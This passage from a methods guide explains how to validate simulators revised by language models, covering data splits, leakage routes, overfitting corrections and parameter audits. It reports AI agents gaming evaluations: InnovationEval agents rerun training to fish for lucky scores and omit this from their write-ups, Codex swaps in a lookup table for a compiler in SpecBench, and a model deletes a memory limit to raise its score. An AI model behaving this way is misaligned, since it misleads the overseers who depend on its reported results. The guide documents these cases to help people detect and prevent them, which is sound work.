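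A split by physical unit also needs a rule about which parameters stay fixed. A coffee simulator calibrated on a ceramic mug will probably fail on a steel one, because the cooling constant k is different. If the authors claim that their simulator works for new mugs without further measurements, k has to keep the value fitted to the ceramic mug. If they claim only that Newton's law of cooling also describes steel mugs, they can refit k on one run with the steel mug and test the result on another.

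Researchers should choose the split before the first revision and describe what the held-out set contains. Of Shulman's 26 test flights, 12 followed the same three-looped path and 21 were slow, so the average error is weak evidence of accuracy on fast or unusual manoeuvres.

### Four leakage routes and how to close them

Held-out trajectories leak most directly through files the language model can read. If the model can list the contents of its working folder, it can open the trajectories or find their values in a log, a plot or an old version of the data. An instruction not to look is hard to enforce, so it is safer to store the trajectories on a computer the model cannot reach and copy the finished simulator there for the final test. If the data are also available online, the model should have no internet access during the revision.

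Scores can also leak held-out data, though less obviously. Suppose the revision loop returns only the size of the error at five seconds on the held-out run that starts at 10 m/s. With c = 0.3, the simulator predicts 2.23 m/s and the score is 0.56, so the true speed must be 1.67 or 2.79 m/s. With c = 0.139, it predicts 5 m/s and the score is 3.33, so the true speed must be 1.67 or 8.33 m/s. Only 1.67 m/s fits both scores, so together they reveal the held-out reading. Computing the held-out error only once, after freezing the code and the parameters, prevents this leak. Any scores needed earlier should come from the selection set.

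A person can pass on the same information. If a researcher sees a poor held-out score, rewrites the prompt and starts again, the held-out trajectories have influenced the revision even though the language model never received them. The held-out set becomes less useful each time the researcher checks another score on it.

The third route is shared preprocessing. Before calibration, a program may rescale the data, smooth them or estimate a quantity such as the room temperature. If it uses all the trajectories to do this, the calibration uses information from the held-out ones. *Observation-Guided Neural Surrogate Learning for Scientific Simulation Emulation* (2026), which describes a neural network that imitates a flood simulator, gives the right rule, which is to fit every such quantity on the training years only and apply it unchanged to the test year. *Tri-Info* splits its trajectories correctly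 but, as the paper states, breaks this rule by fitting a data-compression step on all of them.

Separating training units from test units may not be enough if the units interact. One of the ship networks also received information about nearby vessels. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had report that 73% of a test ship's neighbours in the Danish data, and 67% on the Gulf coast, were training ships. Neighbouring towns in an epidemic could cause the same problem, so a reviewer might have to hold out a whole region.

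Finally, the language model may have memorised published data during training, such as when a famous epidemic peaked or which parameters a textbook simulator uses. Hiding the files does not stop the model from using what it has memorised. The best safeguard is to record new trajectories after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, invented four new games so that the rules could not have been in the model's training data.

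*When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a July 2026 study by Javier Aguilar Martín, reused one of these games, a small variant of chess. Its rules appeared online in October 2025, about five weeks after the knowledge cutoff of the model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked five questions about the rules, the model answered that it did not know, although it could recite the rules of a well-known poker game. Aguilar Martín then gave a smaller version of the model recorded games without the rules and had it write simulators. For a variant of tic-tac-toe, two of five attempts passed the accuracy check, presumably from memory, but none of five passed for the new game.

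Questions like these can reveal memorised data, but a model that fails to answer them may still have been trained on that data. A game missing from one model's training data may be in the next model's, so the report should give the model's version and training cutoff, and the date the test data became public.

### Vid2Sid: new movements for two robots

In Vid2Sid, Qiu and colleagues tested calibrated simulators on movements that two real robots had not made during calibration. The robots were a cable-driven finger with three links and a soft silicone tentacle. People had written both simulators, so the language model changed only their parameters. It adjusted friction, damping, motor inertia and density for the finger, and stiffness, density, damping and Poisson's ratio (how much a material narrows when stretched) for the tentacle.

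In each of ten iterations, Qiu and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro videos of the real and simulated robots making the same movement, along with the current parameters, their permitted ranges, the error and the results of earlier iterations. The model described the differences and proposed new values. In one case it described the simulated finger as too sluggish and cut friction from 143 to 25 and damping from 190 to 30, which reduced the error from 50.1 to 20.7 pixels. Another confident proposal almost doubled the error. After ten iterations, the researchers kept the parameters with the lowest error, so they used the same trajectories for feedback and selection.

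The held-out set had four movements, or control profiles, for each robot. The finger's movements combined large and small swings of two joints. The tentacle's movements combined large and small swings with two speeds, 0.15 and 0.5 cycles per second, although calibration had used only 0.15. The real robot performed each movement three times, and Qiu and colleagues ran each calibration method with three random seeds, which gave 36 measurements per method for each robot.

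The experiment compared Vid2Sid with five standard search methods that receive only the error, not the videos. All had ten iterations, but CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, could try several sets of parameters in each one. The table gives the average held-out error in pixels, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | Finger | Tentacle in air | Tentacle in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vid2Sid | 10.9 ± 6.3 | 53.0 ± 5.3 | 73.3 ± 3.1 |
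| Golden-section search, one parameter at a time | 12.1 ± 0.2 | 53.4 ± 4.8 | 77.8 ± 3.7 |
| CMA-ES | 15.3 ± 4.9 | 52.1 ± 2.9 | 77.6 ± 3.4 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 16.1 ± 2.4 | 62.4 ± 10.4 | 71.7 ± 0.1 |
| Nelder–Mead search | 17.2 ± 3.5 | 57.3 ± 4.2 | 80.7 ± 2.9 |
| Random search | 27.8 ± 17.2 | 54.3 ± 1.9 | 76.1 ± 3.8 |

Vid2Sid had the best average rank, but these results do not establish that it is better than the strongest baselines. On the finger, its errors across three seeds were 8.2, 4.9 and 19.5 pixels, while golden-section search stayed between 11.9 and 12.3. On the tentacle in air, four of the five baselines came within five pixels of Vid2Sid, although the Nelder–Mead average leaves out one failed run.

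The finger results also show why the final test needs new movements. Random search had the lowest average error on the feedback trajectories, 8.3 pixels, and the highest on the held-out ones, 27.8. Of Vid2Sid's three seeds, the third had the lowest feedback error, 5.0 pixels, and the highest held-out error, 19.5. Choosing a seed by its feedback error would therefore have meant choosing the worst one. One possible reason is that the model could change the size of the movements between iterations, so a low feedback error may partly reflect an easier movement.

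Every method had an error above 90 pixels when the tentacle made large swings at the faster speed, although the averages across the four held-out movements were 52 to 62 pixels. A claim about the slower movements would therefore be much easier to defend than a claim about fast ones.

Qiu and colleagues also used the held-out movements to test simpler versions of Vid2Sid. Removing the videos raised the error on the finger by 66% but lowered it on the tentacle from 58.9 to 36.8 pixels. Anyone who chooses the version without videos for the tentacle because of this result needs new held-out movements to measure its error, because these four were used to make the choice.

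### Correct motion with the wrong parameters

Nobody knows the exact friction inside the real finger, so the hardware test cannot show whether a method found the right value. Qiu and colleagues therefore replaced each real robot with a second simulation whose parameters they had set. Vid2Sid's values were wrong by an average of 8.7% for the finger and 12.4% for the tentacle, compared with 28–58% and 36–99% for the baselines.

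The held-out errors differed much less. For the simulated tentacle, the held-out error was 10.0 pixels for CMA-ES and 8.9 for Vid2Sid, although the parameters from CMA-ES were wrong by 99% on average. Wrong parameters can offset one another even on new movements, as stiffness and density probably did here. A good held-out result therefore supports claims about how the tentacle moves under similar commands, but not about its stiffness.

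For the underwater test, Qiu and colleagues fixed the tentacle's four body parameters at the values from Vid2Sid's best run in air, then let every method fit only the water's density and two drag coefficients. The held-out errors ranged from 71.7 to 80.7 pixels, and random search beat three of the other methods. Because even the best method left a large error, Qiu and colleagues blame the simulator's simple drag model, which leaves out effects such as turbulence.

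That explanation is plausible, but the body parameters could also be wrong. All the methods used the same frozen values, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. A fairer test of whether the body parameters carry over to water would repeat the experiment with the values each of the other methods found in air.

### Swim2Real: withheld frequencies and a missing control test

*Swim2Real* (Qiu, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to calibrate 16 parameters of a simulated robotic fish. Gemini proposes a change to the parameters, and the program tries the full change, then half and then a quarter of it, until the error falls. The main experiment used all eight recordings of the real robot, each at a different tail-beat frequency, as feedback. The lowest error so far, averaged over 40 simulator evaluations, was 53 mm smaller than in a control that randomly reassigned the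 proposed changes to other parameters. This suggests that the proposals contained useful information, but it does not show how well the fitted simulator predicts new conditions.

For that, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with eight random starting points. They calibrated the simulator on five frequencies between 0.5 and 2.25 cycles per second, froze its parameters, and tested it once on the other three frequencies.

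| Method | Average error at the three withheld frequencies |
|---|---|
| Swim2Real | 53.1 ± 3.8 mm |
| Random changes with the same step sizes | 102.2 ± 64.9 mm |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.4 ± 28.5 mm |
| Swim2Real fitted to all eight frequencies | 61.6 ± 22.1 mm |

Swim2Real beat random changes from seven of the eight starting points and Bayesian optimisation from six, although the 95% interval for the comparison with Bayesian optimisation included zero. Its error is about 9% of the fish's 0.6-metre length. Fitting all eight frequencies did not lower the error at the three test frequencies, perhaps because that search also had to match the other five.

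This is a fairly easy test of new inputs, because each withheld frequency lies between two that the calibration used, and all the recordings show the same fish. The researchers acknowledge that they had also used the withheld recordings while developing the method. Withholding them from the final calibration kept them out of the feedback set, but they could already have influenced the design of the prompt or the search. New recordings at higher frequencies would be a stronger test.

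A further test, by downstream control, is to train a controller in the simulator and measure whether it makes the real robot do what researchers want. Qiu and colleagues played motor commands from simulated controllers on the real robotic fish in ten trials, and it moved forward in all of them, by 0.38 metres on average. But the controllers came from an earlier simulator, and the fish received no feedback about its position. The trials show that the robot can execute such commands, but they provide no evidence about the new calibration. Testing that would require controllers trained in the newly calibrated simulator, a measured target, and a comparison with controllers from a baseline simulator.

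### Held-out games and rare rules

Game simulators allow an exact count of mistakes because every predicted move is either right or wrong. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python simulators for ten games. The model received the rules and five recorded games, and revised its code until the code reproduced those games perfectly or the budget ran out. The final test used 10,000 transitions (each a move with the situation before and after it) from 100 separate games. Each player in those games either moved at random or planned ahead with the true rules.

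The simulators were highly accurate on the test for the five games without hidden information. For four of the five games with hidden information, they reproduced the feedback games perfectly and got at least 98% of the test transitions right. For the fifth, gin rummy, they got 78% right on the feedback games and 75% on the test, even after 500 calls to the model.

The gap was larger in a harder version of the task, in which the recorded games did not show the hidden information. The model had to write a function that infers a possible hidden history from what one player has seen. For a bargaining game, this function passed every check on the five feedback games but only 67% of the checks on the test games.

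Even 100% accuracy on held-out games can be misleading if the players in them move at random. For *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín added a rule to the chess variant: if neither player has lost their general after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent players, which lasted longer.

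If a rule decides a fraction r of games, the probability that N independent games all miss it is

(1 − r)^N

With r = 0.025, a check on 40 random games misses the rule 36% of the time. A reviewer would need about 120 random games to reduce that risk to 5%. Five games between competent players would reduce it to 3%.

A small version of GPT-5.4 wrote 20 simulators from a set of rules that left out the new rule. Nine of them passed the check with 100% accuracy because the new rule had not decided any of the sampled games. A planning program that used these nine simulators to choose its moves won 34.5% of its games against an opponent that planned with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both players had the true rules, the figure was about 50%.

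Some of that loss may come from other mistakes in the generated code. To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín tested a hand-written simulator that lacked only this rule. The planner's win rate with this simulator was 40.4%, compared with 49.5% when both players had the true rules, over 4,800 games in total. The incomplete simulator was correct in more than 98% of the situations the planner examined, so an average over situations almost hides the fault.

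Adding examples of the rule to the feedback set exposed the fault, but the model did not correct it. With 54 such examples and up to 12 rounds of revision, accuracy stayed at 95.9% and the code still lacked the rule. When the prompt stated the rule, the model wrote correct code on the first attempt. Each condition used one simulator, so the exact figures are uncertain, but every attempt to teach the rule by example failed.

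In another test, Aguilar Martín built a small game with hidden information and a deliberately faulty function for inferring that information. The function made no mistakes in 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games, yet a player who relied on it lost every game. Replacing one random game with a game played by a competent player exposed four mistakes.

Physical simulators can fail in the same way on rare events. Suppose a power grid comes close to a voltage collapse on 1% of days. If those days occur independently, a held-out set of 30 random days will include none of them 74% of the time. To support a claim that the simulator can help prevent a collapse, researchers have to deliberately select held-out trajectories from such days.

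## Overfitting to the trajectories used as feedback

Suppose a language model revises the coffee simulator twenty times against the same five recordings, and the average error on those recordings falls from 2.0 to 1.2 °C. On new cups, the error is still 2.0 °C. The program has overfitted, meaning that it does better on the data used to revise it than on new data. Overfitting has three common causes: the program may fit noise or quirks in the recordings, the loop may pick whichever of many equally good programs happens to score best on them, or the model may write code that recognises the recordings. A defence against one of these may not prevent the others.

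### Fitting noise and quirks

Someone may have opened a window twelve minutes into one recording, making the coffee cool faster from then on. A language model given feedback showing large errors after minute 12 may add a term that raises the cooling coefficient k at that time. The error on this recording falls, but the simulator now predicts faster cooling after minute 12 for all the other cups too.

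For random noise, a formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose the readings have independent errors with standard deviation σ, and a researcher fits p parameters to n readings by least squares. If the model is linear in its parameters and can represent the true curve, the expected squared errors are

readings used for the fit: σ² × (1 − p/n)

new readings at the same times: σ² × (1 + p/n)

With 20 readings and σ = 0.5 °C, the square roots of these are as follows.

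| Parameters | Error on the fitted readings | Error on new readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 °C | 0.52 °C |
| 10 | 0.35 °C | 0.61 °C |

Eight unnecessary parameters lower the error on the fitted readings by 25% and raise it on new readings by 17%. Most simulators are not linear in their parameters, so the formula is only approximate for them. It probably underestimates overfitting when a language model also chooses the equations, because the model may try many and p counts only the parameters in the final ones.

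A fit can also fail on new runs when the data contain no noise, as the drag simulator's did because its equation was wrong.

### The luckiest of many candidates

Suppose a loop produces 100 epidemic simulators that are all equally good, each with a true error of 10 cases per day. Their scores still differ, because a score comes from a limited number of trajectories and, in a random simulator, a limited number of runs. If the noise in each score is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest of N scores is on average

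expected best score = 10 − 0.5 × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates | m(N) | Expected best score | Apparent error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9.58 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.23 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.75 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8.38 | 16.2% |

Reporting only the best of 100 candidates would show a 12.5% reduction in error even with no real improvement. This false reduction grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the noise. Scoring on a quarter as many trajectories would double the noise to 1.0 and the false reduction to 25%.

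This example is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes the scores are independent. If every candidate is tested on the same trajectories, a difficult trajectory raises all the scores, and this shared noise doesn't affect which candidate scores best. With a correlation of 0.75 between the scores, the expected best score is 9.37, and the inflation is half what it is with independent scores.

In a real loop, some candidates are better than others. Suppose the true errors also vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With independent noise, the lowest of 100 scores is then 8.23 on average, while the selected candidate's true error averages 9.11. Choosing the lowest score still reduced the true error, but half of the apparent improvement is luck. Scoring the selected candidate again on fresh trajectories removes that half.

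Two agents inflated their results in this way in InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI that concerned language-model training rather than simulation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. When the agents failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

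Epoch compared both methods with one that human researchers had published after the models' training data ended. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch excluded the gains from reruns and allowed for Sol's slower training. Fable 5's method had no real benefit. The transcripts show both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were deliberately cheating or confused.

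According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately, which makes the average error look lower than choosing one run for all the datasets would. Suppose 20 equally good simulators each have a true error of 10 in four cities, and the noise in each city's score has a standard deviation of 0.5. Choosing the simulator with the lowest average gives an expected score of 9.53, because averaging over four cities halves the noise. Choosing the best simulator for each city gives 9.07. That average combines scores from different simulators, so a reviewer who re-runs any one of them will probably get a worse result.

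A reader can estimate the inflation only if the report gives the number of candidates and reruns, including abandoned ones. If the simulator is random, a reviewer can also measure the inflation by scoring the unchanged baseline once per candidate, with a different seed each time, and taking the best score. This captures luck from the simulator's random numbers, but not from which trajectories the researchers happened to record.

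### Programs that recognise the test cases

A language model could reduce the coffee simulator's feedback error to zero by writing a rule that returns the recorded temperatures whenever the coffee starts at 90 °C and the room is at 20 °C. The program would then use no physics for that cup. A milder version would apply Newton's law of cooling in general but change the cooling constant k whenever the coffee starts at exactly 90 °C.

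The clearest measured examples come from systems software, such as compilers and databases. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and a set of tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a held-out test might join them, group the rows and filter the groups. Zhao and colleagues define

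gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the stored outputs instead of compiling anything. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Codex had already written a real 7,900-line compiler in the same run, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program around Codex kept the candidate with the highest score on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler and returned the table.

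Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find the columns that a join had added. A simulator can fail the same way if its heating and evaporation routines are each correct but use separate copies of the temperature.

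Almost every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so those tests could hardly distinguish good programs from bad ones. The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap. Their results suggest that it is only partly caused by agents gaming the visible tests, which is the explanation they give. They also tested a compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. This gap of 14.5 points cannot come from overfitting to the visible tests, because the compiler was never tuned to SpecBench. It arose mainly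 because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which its own tests had not covered. Some of the gap for other programs may also arise because the held-out tests are harder than the visible ones or test different things.

A reviewer can look for memorised cases in a simulator by changing an input slightly and checking whether the output jumps. Under Newton's law of cooling, starting the coffee at 90.1 °C instead of 90 °C changes its temperature after ten minutes by 0.06 °C. In a program with a rule for exactly 90 °C, the same change may shift the result by several degrees. The test is less useful for systems in which a small change can cause a real jump, such as a grid with a relay that trips at a certain voltage. The reviewer can also search the code for numbers copied from the recordings.

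### How scores use up a held-out set

Scores can leak information about held-out data even when the language model never sees the files, as the drag example showed. Selection adds to this problem if the loop keeps a revision whenever the error on the held-out trajectories falls, because some of the programs it keeps will be ones that happen to fit those trajectories. The trajectories then belong to the feedback set.

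The risk of overfitting is greatest when later candidates build on earlier scores. If 1,000 programs answer a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best will get about 55% right by luck. A majority vote among the roughly 500 programs that scored above 50% will get about 71% right on this test but only 50% on new questions. *The Ladder*, a 2015 paper by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt on machine learning competitions, describes this attack and shows that the error in the score can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test cases. If the programs do not depend on earlier scores, the error grows only as √(ln k / n).

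A revision loop does something similar when it shows a language model the best earlier programs and prompts it to write a new one that combines their strengths. The inflation is usually smaller than with the majority vote, because the model exploits the scores less efficiently.

In an earlier version of the SpecBench study, Zhao and colleagues measured how the problem changes over a long search. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training job that used it. The gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible score and the share that improved on the hidden one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Not all of this gap is overfitting, because a real improvement to a small part of a job may have no measurable effect on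 the whole job.

### The reusable holdout

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published *The reusable holdout*, which shows how researchers can question the same held-out set many times without overfitting to it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the researcher and the held-out data. For a simulator, a question would be the average error of one candidate, rescaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the largest possible error. The algorithm then does the following:

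1. It calculates the average error on the feedback set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, after adding random noise to the comparison.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the error on the feedback set.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out error with some noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
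5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05. If a candidate has a feedback error of 0.10 and a held-out error of 0.12, the researcher will probably receive 0.10 and learn only that the two errors are similar. If the feedback error is 0.04 and the held-out error is 0.20, the researcher receives a number close to 0.20 and loses one unit of the budget. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics while revealing almost nothing about any one record. Here the noise keeps the answers from depending much on any one held-out case.

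The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer lies within a chosen distance τ of the candidate's average error on the whole population. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the number of held-out cases this requires is

n ≈ √B × ln(m) / τ²

where m is the total number of questions and B is the budget. Questions that reveal no overfitting therefore cost very little, since m appears only in a logarithm.

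Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 irrelevant variables and random labels, so no program's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They selected the variables that appeared to predict the labels in both the training set and the held-out set. When they reused the 10,000 held-out cases in the ordinary way, the resulting program appeared to be about 63% accurate, whereas the accuracy reported with Thresholdout stayed close to 50%.

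### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reveals only the best score so far. It lowers that score only when a new candidate beats it by more than a fixed step, and rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the step. With a step of 0.5 °C, a series of coffee simulators would produce these results.

| Candidate | Actual held-out error | Score that the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 °C | 2.0 °C |
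| 2 | 1.8 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 3 | 1.3 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 4 | 1.1 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 5 | 0.9 °C | 1.0 °C |

The researcher does not find out that candidates 2 and 4 are improvements. This limits how much anyone can learn about the held-out data, because the score can fall only a few times before reaching zero.

For errors between 0 and 1, Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score stays close to the true error of the best candidate so far. With a suitable step, the difference is at most about

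(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

multiplied by a constant, where k is again the number of submissions and n the number of test cases. The guarantee covers only the best score, whereas Thresholdout's covers every answer. They also describe a version that needs no fixed step. It compares the new candidate with the best one case by case and requires the average improvement to exceed its standard error.

### Why a few long trajectories fit poorly

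Both guarantees assume that the held-out cases are independent draws from one population. Readings from one trajectory are not independent, so a researcher with 12 recordings of 10,000 readings each has n = 12, not n = 120,000.

With so few cases, the guarantees are almost uninformative. Thresholdout needs roughly 1,500 independent trajectories, ignoring constant factors, to answer 100 questions to within 0.1 with a budget of 10. For 100 submissions, the Ladder's formula gives an error of 0.11 with 10,000 cases but 0.84 with 12, where 1 is the largest possible error. Even for a single question asked once, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1 gives a margin of ±0.39 at 95% confidence with 12 trajectories.

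A trajectory's error may also have no upper limit, because an unstable simulator can predict a temperature of a million degrees. Researchers can cap the error, but the guarantee then applies only to the capped error. The recordings may not be independent either, for example if all 12 come from one robot or one afternoon.

Thresholdout also works badly when the held-out trajectories are chosen to cover new conditions. Suppose the feedback set contains slow movements and the held-out set contains fast ones. The errors on the two sets will differ for nearly every candidate, including those that have not overfitted, so the algorithm will soon use up its budget.

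These guarantees cover the worst case, and ordinary feedback loops may do better than the formulas imply. Even with small sets, a loop should return as little information as possible about the held-out trajectories, and only when an improvement is large compared with the noise.

### More varied feedback

A draught in one recording will influence the simulator less if the feedback set contains nine other recordings without it. Varied cases also make memorisation harder. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad test sets. It describes experiments in which language models revised algorithms for ten problems in computer systems, such as scheduling jobs in the cloud. A scheduling algorithm tested on only one pattern of available machines during the search did worse on new workloads. In most of the experiments, a person had written the simulator that scored the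 algorithms, and the models did not revise it.

More feedback cases do not always help. In SpecBench, adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points for the database, increased it by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed it on several other tasks. The database has only 11 held-out tests, so a single test changes its score by about 9 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help when the agent can solve the problem but lacks the feedback to do so, and can make things worse when the task is too hard for the agent.

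The amount of detail in the feedback matters as well as the number of cases. Cheng and colleagues tested three levels of detail on one scheduling problem. The language model's algorithms lowered costs by 7.7% when it was given only the total cost, 13.0% when it was given the five worst cases and 10.2% when it was given a full breakdown of every case. They attribute the smaller reduction with the full breakdown than with the five worst cases to overfitting. This is one problem, and the placebo experiment on software tests found no clear benefit from accurate details, so researchers should compare several levels of detail on their own simulator.

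When trajectories are hard to collect, each recording used as feedback leaves one fewer for selection or the final test. It is therefore better to choose a few varied recordings than many similar ones. Five recordings of cooling cups with different starting temperatures and mugs give the model more information than ten nearly identical ones.

### Penalties for complexity and memorisation

A loop can also add a penalty to the score of any program that looks overfitted. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, do this in DIO-Agent, which writes general programs from examples of inputs and outputs. For instance, it may see that 12 gives 2, 2, 3 and 30 gives 2, 3, 5, and has to discover that the rule is factoring into primes. DIO-Agent introduces the examples in stages. At stage s, it scores a program p as

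S_s(p) = Acc_s(p) − λ_c × Ω_comp(p) − λ_h × Ω_hard(p)

Acc_s is the share of the current examples that the program gets right. Ω_comp measures complexity, for example by program length. Ω_hard measures memorisation, for example by how many of the given examples appear in the code. Both weights, λ_c and λ_h, are 0.1.

Suppose the complexity and memorisation penalties each range from 0 to 1 and have a weight of 0.1. A table of memorised answers might have an accuracy of 1, a complexity of 0.8 and a memorisation of 1, which gives a score of 1 − 0.08 − 0.1 = 0.82. A general rule with an accuracy of 0.9, a complexity of 0.2 and no memorisation scores higher, at 0.88. If the rule's accuracy were 0.8, it would score 0.78, which is lower than the table's score.

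Under the same assumption, these weights would not have ranked the real compiler in SpecBench above the lookup table. The two penalties could subtract at most 0.2 from the lookup table's score, leaving it at 0.77, still far above the real compiler's 0.53. Larger weights would change the order but could also reject programs that need to be long. Excluding a program that copies recorded answers may be safer than lowering its score.

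Dong and colleagues found that 42 of DIO-Agent's runs failed the held-out tests, and 36 of these had a perfect score on the visible examples. The failed programs averaged 834 characters and the successful ones 250. Length is therefore a useful warning sign, although harder problems may lead to both longer programs and more failures. The main comparison removed other parts of DIO-Agent one at a time but not the penalties, so it doesn't show how much the penalties helped.

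These penalties need no extra trajectories, so they are attractive when data are scarce. However, a memorisation penalty based on copied numbers misses recordings that the model has encoded in a simulator's fitted parameters. A complexity penalty can also remove real physics. Including evaporation makes the coffee program longer, and if the feedback set contains only lukewarm coffee, the extra term will hardly reduce the error, so the penalty will favour a program without it.

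### Protecting the score

A language model can also lower its score by changing the problem. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it had to distribute the parts of a neural network, called experts, evenly across processors, and it achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. In another, it deleted the variable that held a processor's memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued without the limit. Such changes were more common when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only a marked section. For the coffee simulator, the marked section would contain the cooling law but not the starting temperature, the duration or the code that reads the thermometer data.

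Asking the model to look for such behaviour in its own work protects less reliably. In the earlier SpecBench study, Zhao and colleagues had agents review their history whenever the visible score improved. The share of tasks where the visible score improved but the hidden score did not fell from 78.5% to 59.1% for the graphics programs, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% for a set of algorithm problems.

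When the same program can get different scores, Cheng and colleagues advise taking the median of several evaluations. This takes more computing time and reduces the effect of randomness in the simulator, but not the effect of which trajectories happened to be chosen.

### Less precise scores

Rounding each score limits what the model can learn from it, but a candidate can still win by luck. Suppose the loop rounds every score to a whole number in the example with 100 equally good epidemic simulators. Each candidate has a 16% chance of scoring below 9.5, so at least one will almost certainly round to 9 or lower, and the reported error reduction will be at least 10%.

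The Ladder's fixed step works better here. With a baseline of 10 and a step of 2, the display changes only if a candidate scores below 8, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does so by luck is about 0.3%. But the Ladder also hides real progress, since a simulator with a true error of 8.5 would score below 8 only 16% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues recommend smooth, detailed scores because they help a search make small improvements. Researchers can follow both pieces of advice by giving detailed scores on the feedback set and a coarse answer, or none, on the selection set.

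### A separate selection set and one final test

Comparing the finished programs on a selection set exposes those that memorised the feedback set, provided the language model never receives the selection scores. The winner's error on the selection set will still be too low, because choosing the lowest error favours lucky scores, so the report should give the winner's error on the held-out set instead.

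Scoring fewer finalists reduces the inflation without requiring more data. In the epidemic example, using the feedback set to narrow 100 candidates to three lowers the expected inflation on the selection set from 1.25 to 0.42. However, the feedback set may favour overfitted programs, so the program that generalises best may not reach the final three.

Choosing the size of the selection set is harder when each trajectory requires a test flight or a week in a laboratory. In the earlier example, the true errors of 100 epidemic simulators vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If scoring on 16 trajectories adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the simulator with the lowest measured error has a true error of 9.11 on average. With only four trajectories, the noise doubles and the average true error of the selected simulator is 9.44, so more than a third of the real improvement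 is lost. Whether to use the smaller set depends on what the other 12 trajectories would add to the final test.

If the reference trajectories come from a trusted simulator, researchers can usually avoid this trade-off by generating new ones. If they come from real experiments, researchers can instead repeat the whole loop with different recordings withheld. With ten recordings, they can run it five times, withholding a different pair each time and testing the resulting program once on that pair. All ten recordings then contribute to the test. Cheng and colleagues' searches cost at most $30 for 100 rounds, so five searches could be much cheaper than one extra flight, though slow simulators would raise the cost.

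Each of the five loops has to start without any programs, prompts or suggestions from the others. The average result shows how well the loop tends to work on new recordings of the same kind. It is not a test of the program the researchers would release if they ran the loop once more on all ten recordings.

A final test can also give a disappointing result by chance, particularly with few trajectories. A second attempt on the same trajectories would no longer be a held-out test, so the researchers can either report the first result with its uncertainty or collect new trajectories before testing the next version.

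## Auditing which parameters changed and which did not

A held-out test can show that a revised simulator predicts better than the baseline, but not which change caused the improvement. Suppose researchers report that they lowered the coffee simulator's cooling constant k from 0.05 to 0.04 per minute, added evaporation, and cut the error by 40%. If the language model also halved the time step and nobody mentioned it, the smaller step may account for part of the 40%. In a parameter audit, reviewers look for such omissions by comparing every parameter in the two versions and checking the differences against the reported changes.

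### The audit step by step

1. List every physical and numerical parameter, and also the evaluation parameters, such as the error measure and the readings it covers.
2. Run both versions and record the value of each parameter while the program is running, with its unit.
3. Compare the two sets of values.
4. Sort the differences into declared changes, undeclared changes, and declared changes that have no effect on the output.
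5. Re-run the revised version with changes reverted, to measure how much each one contributed.

For the coffee simulator, the first four steps might give this table.

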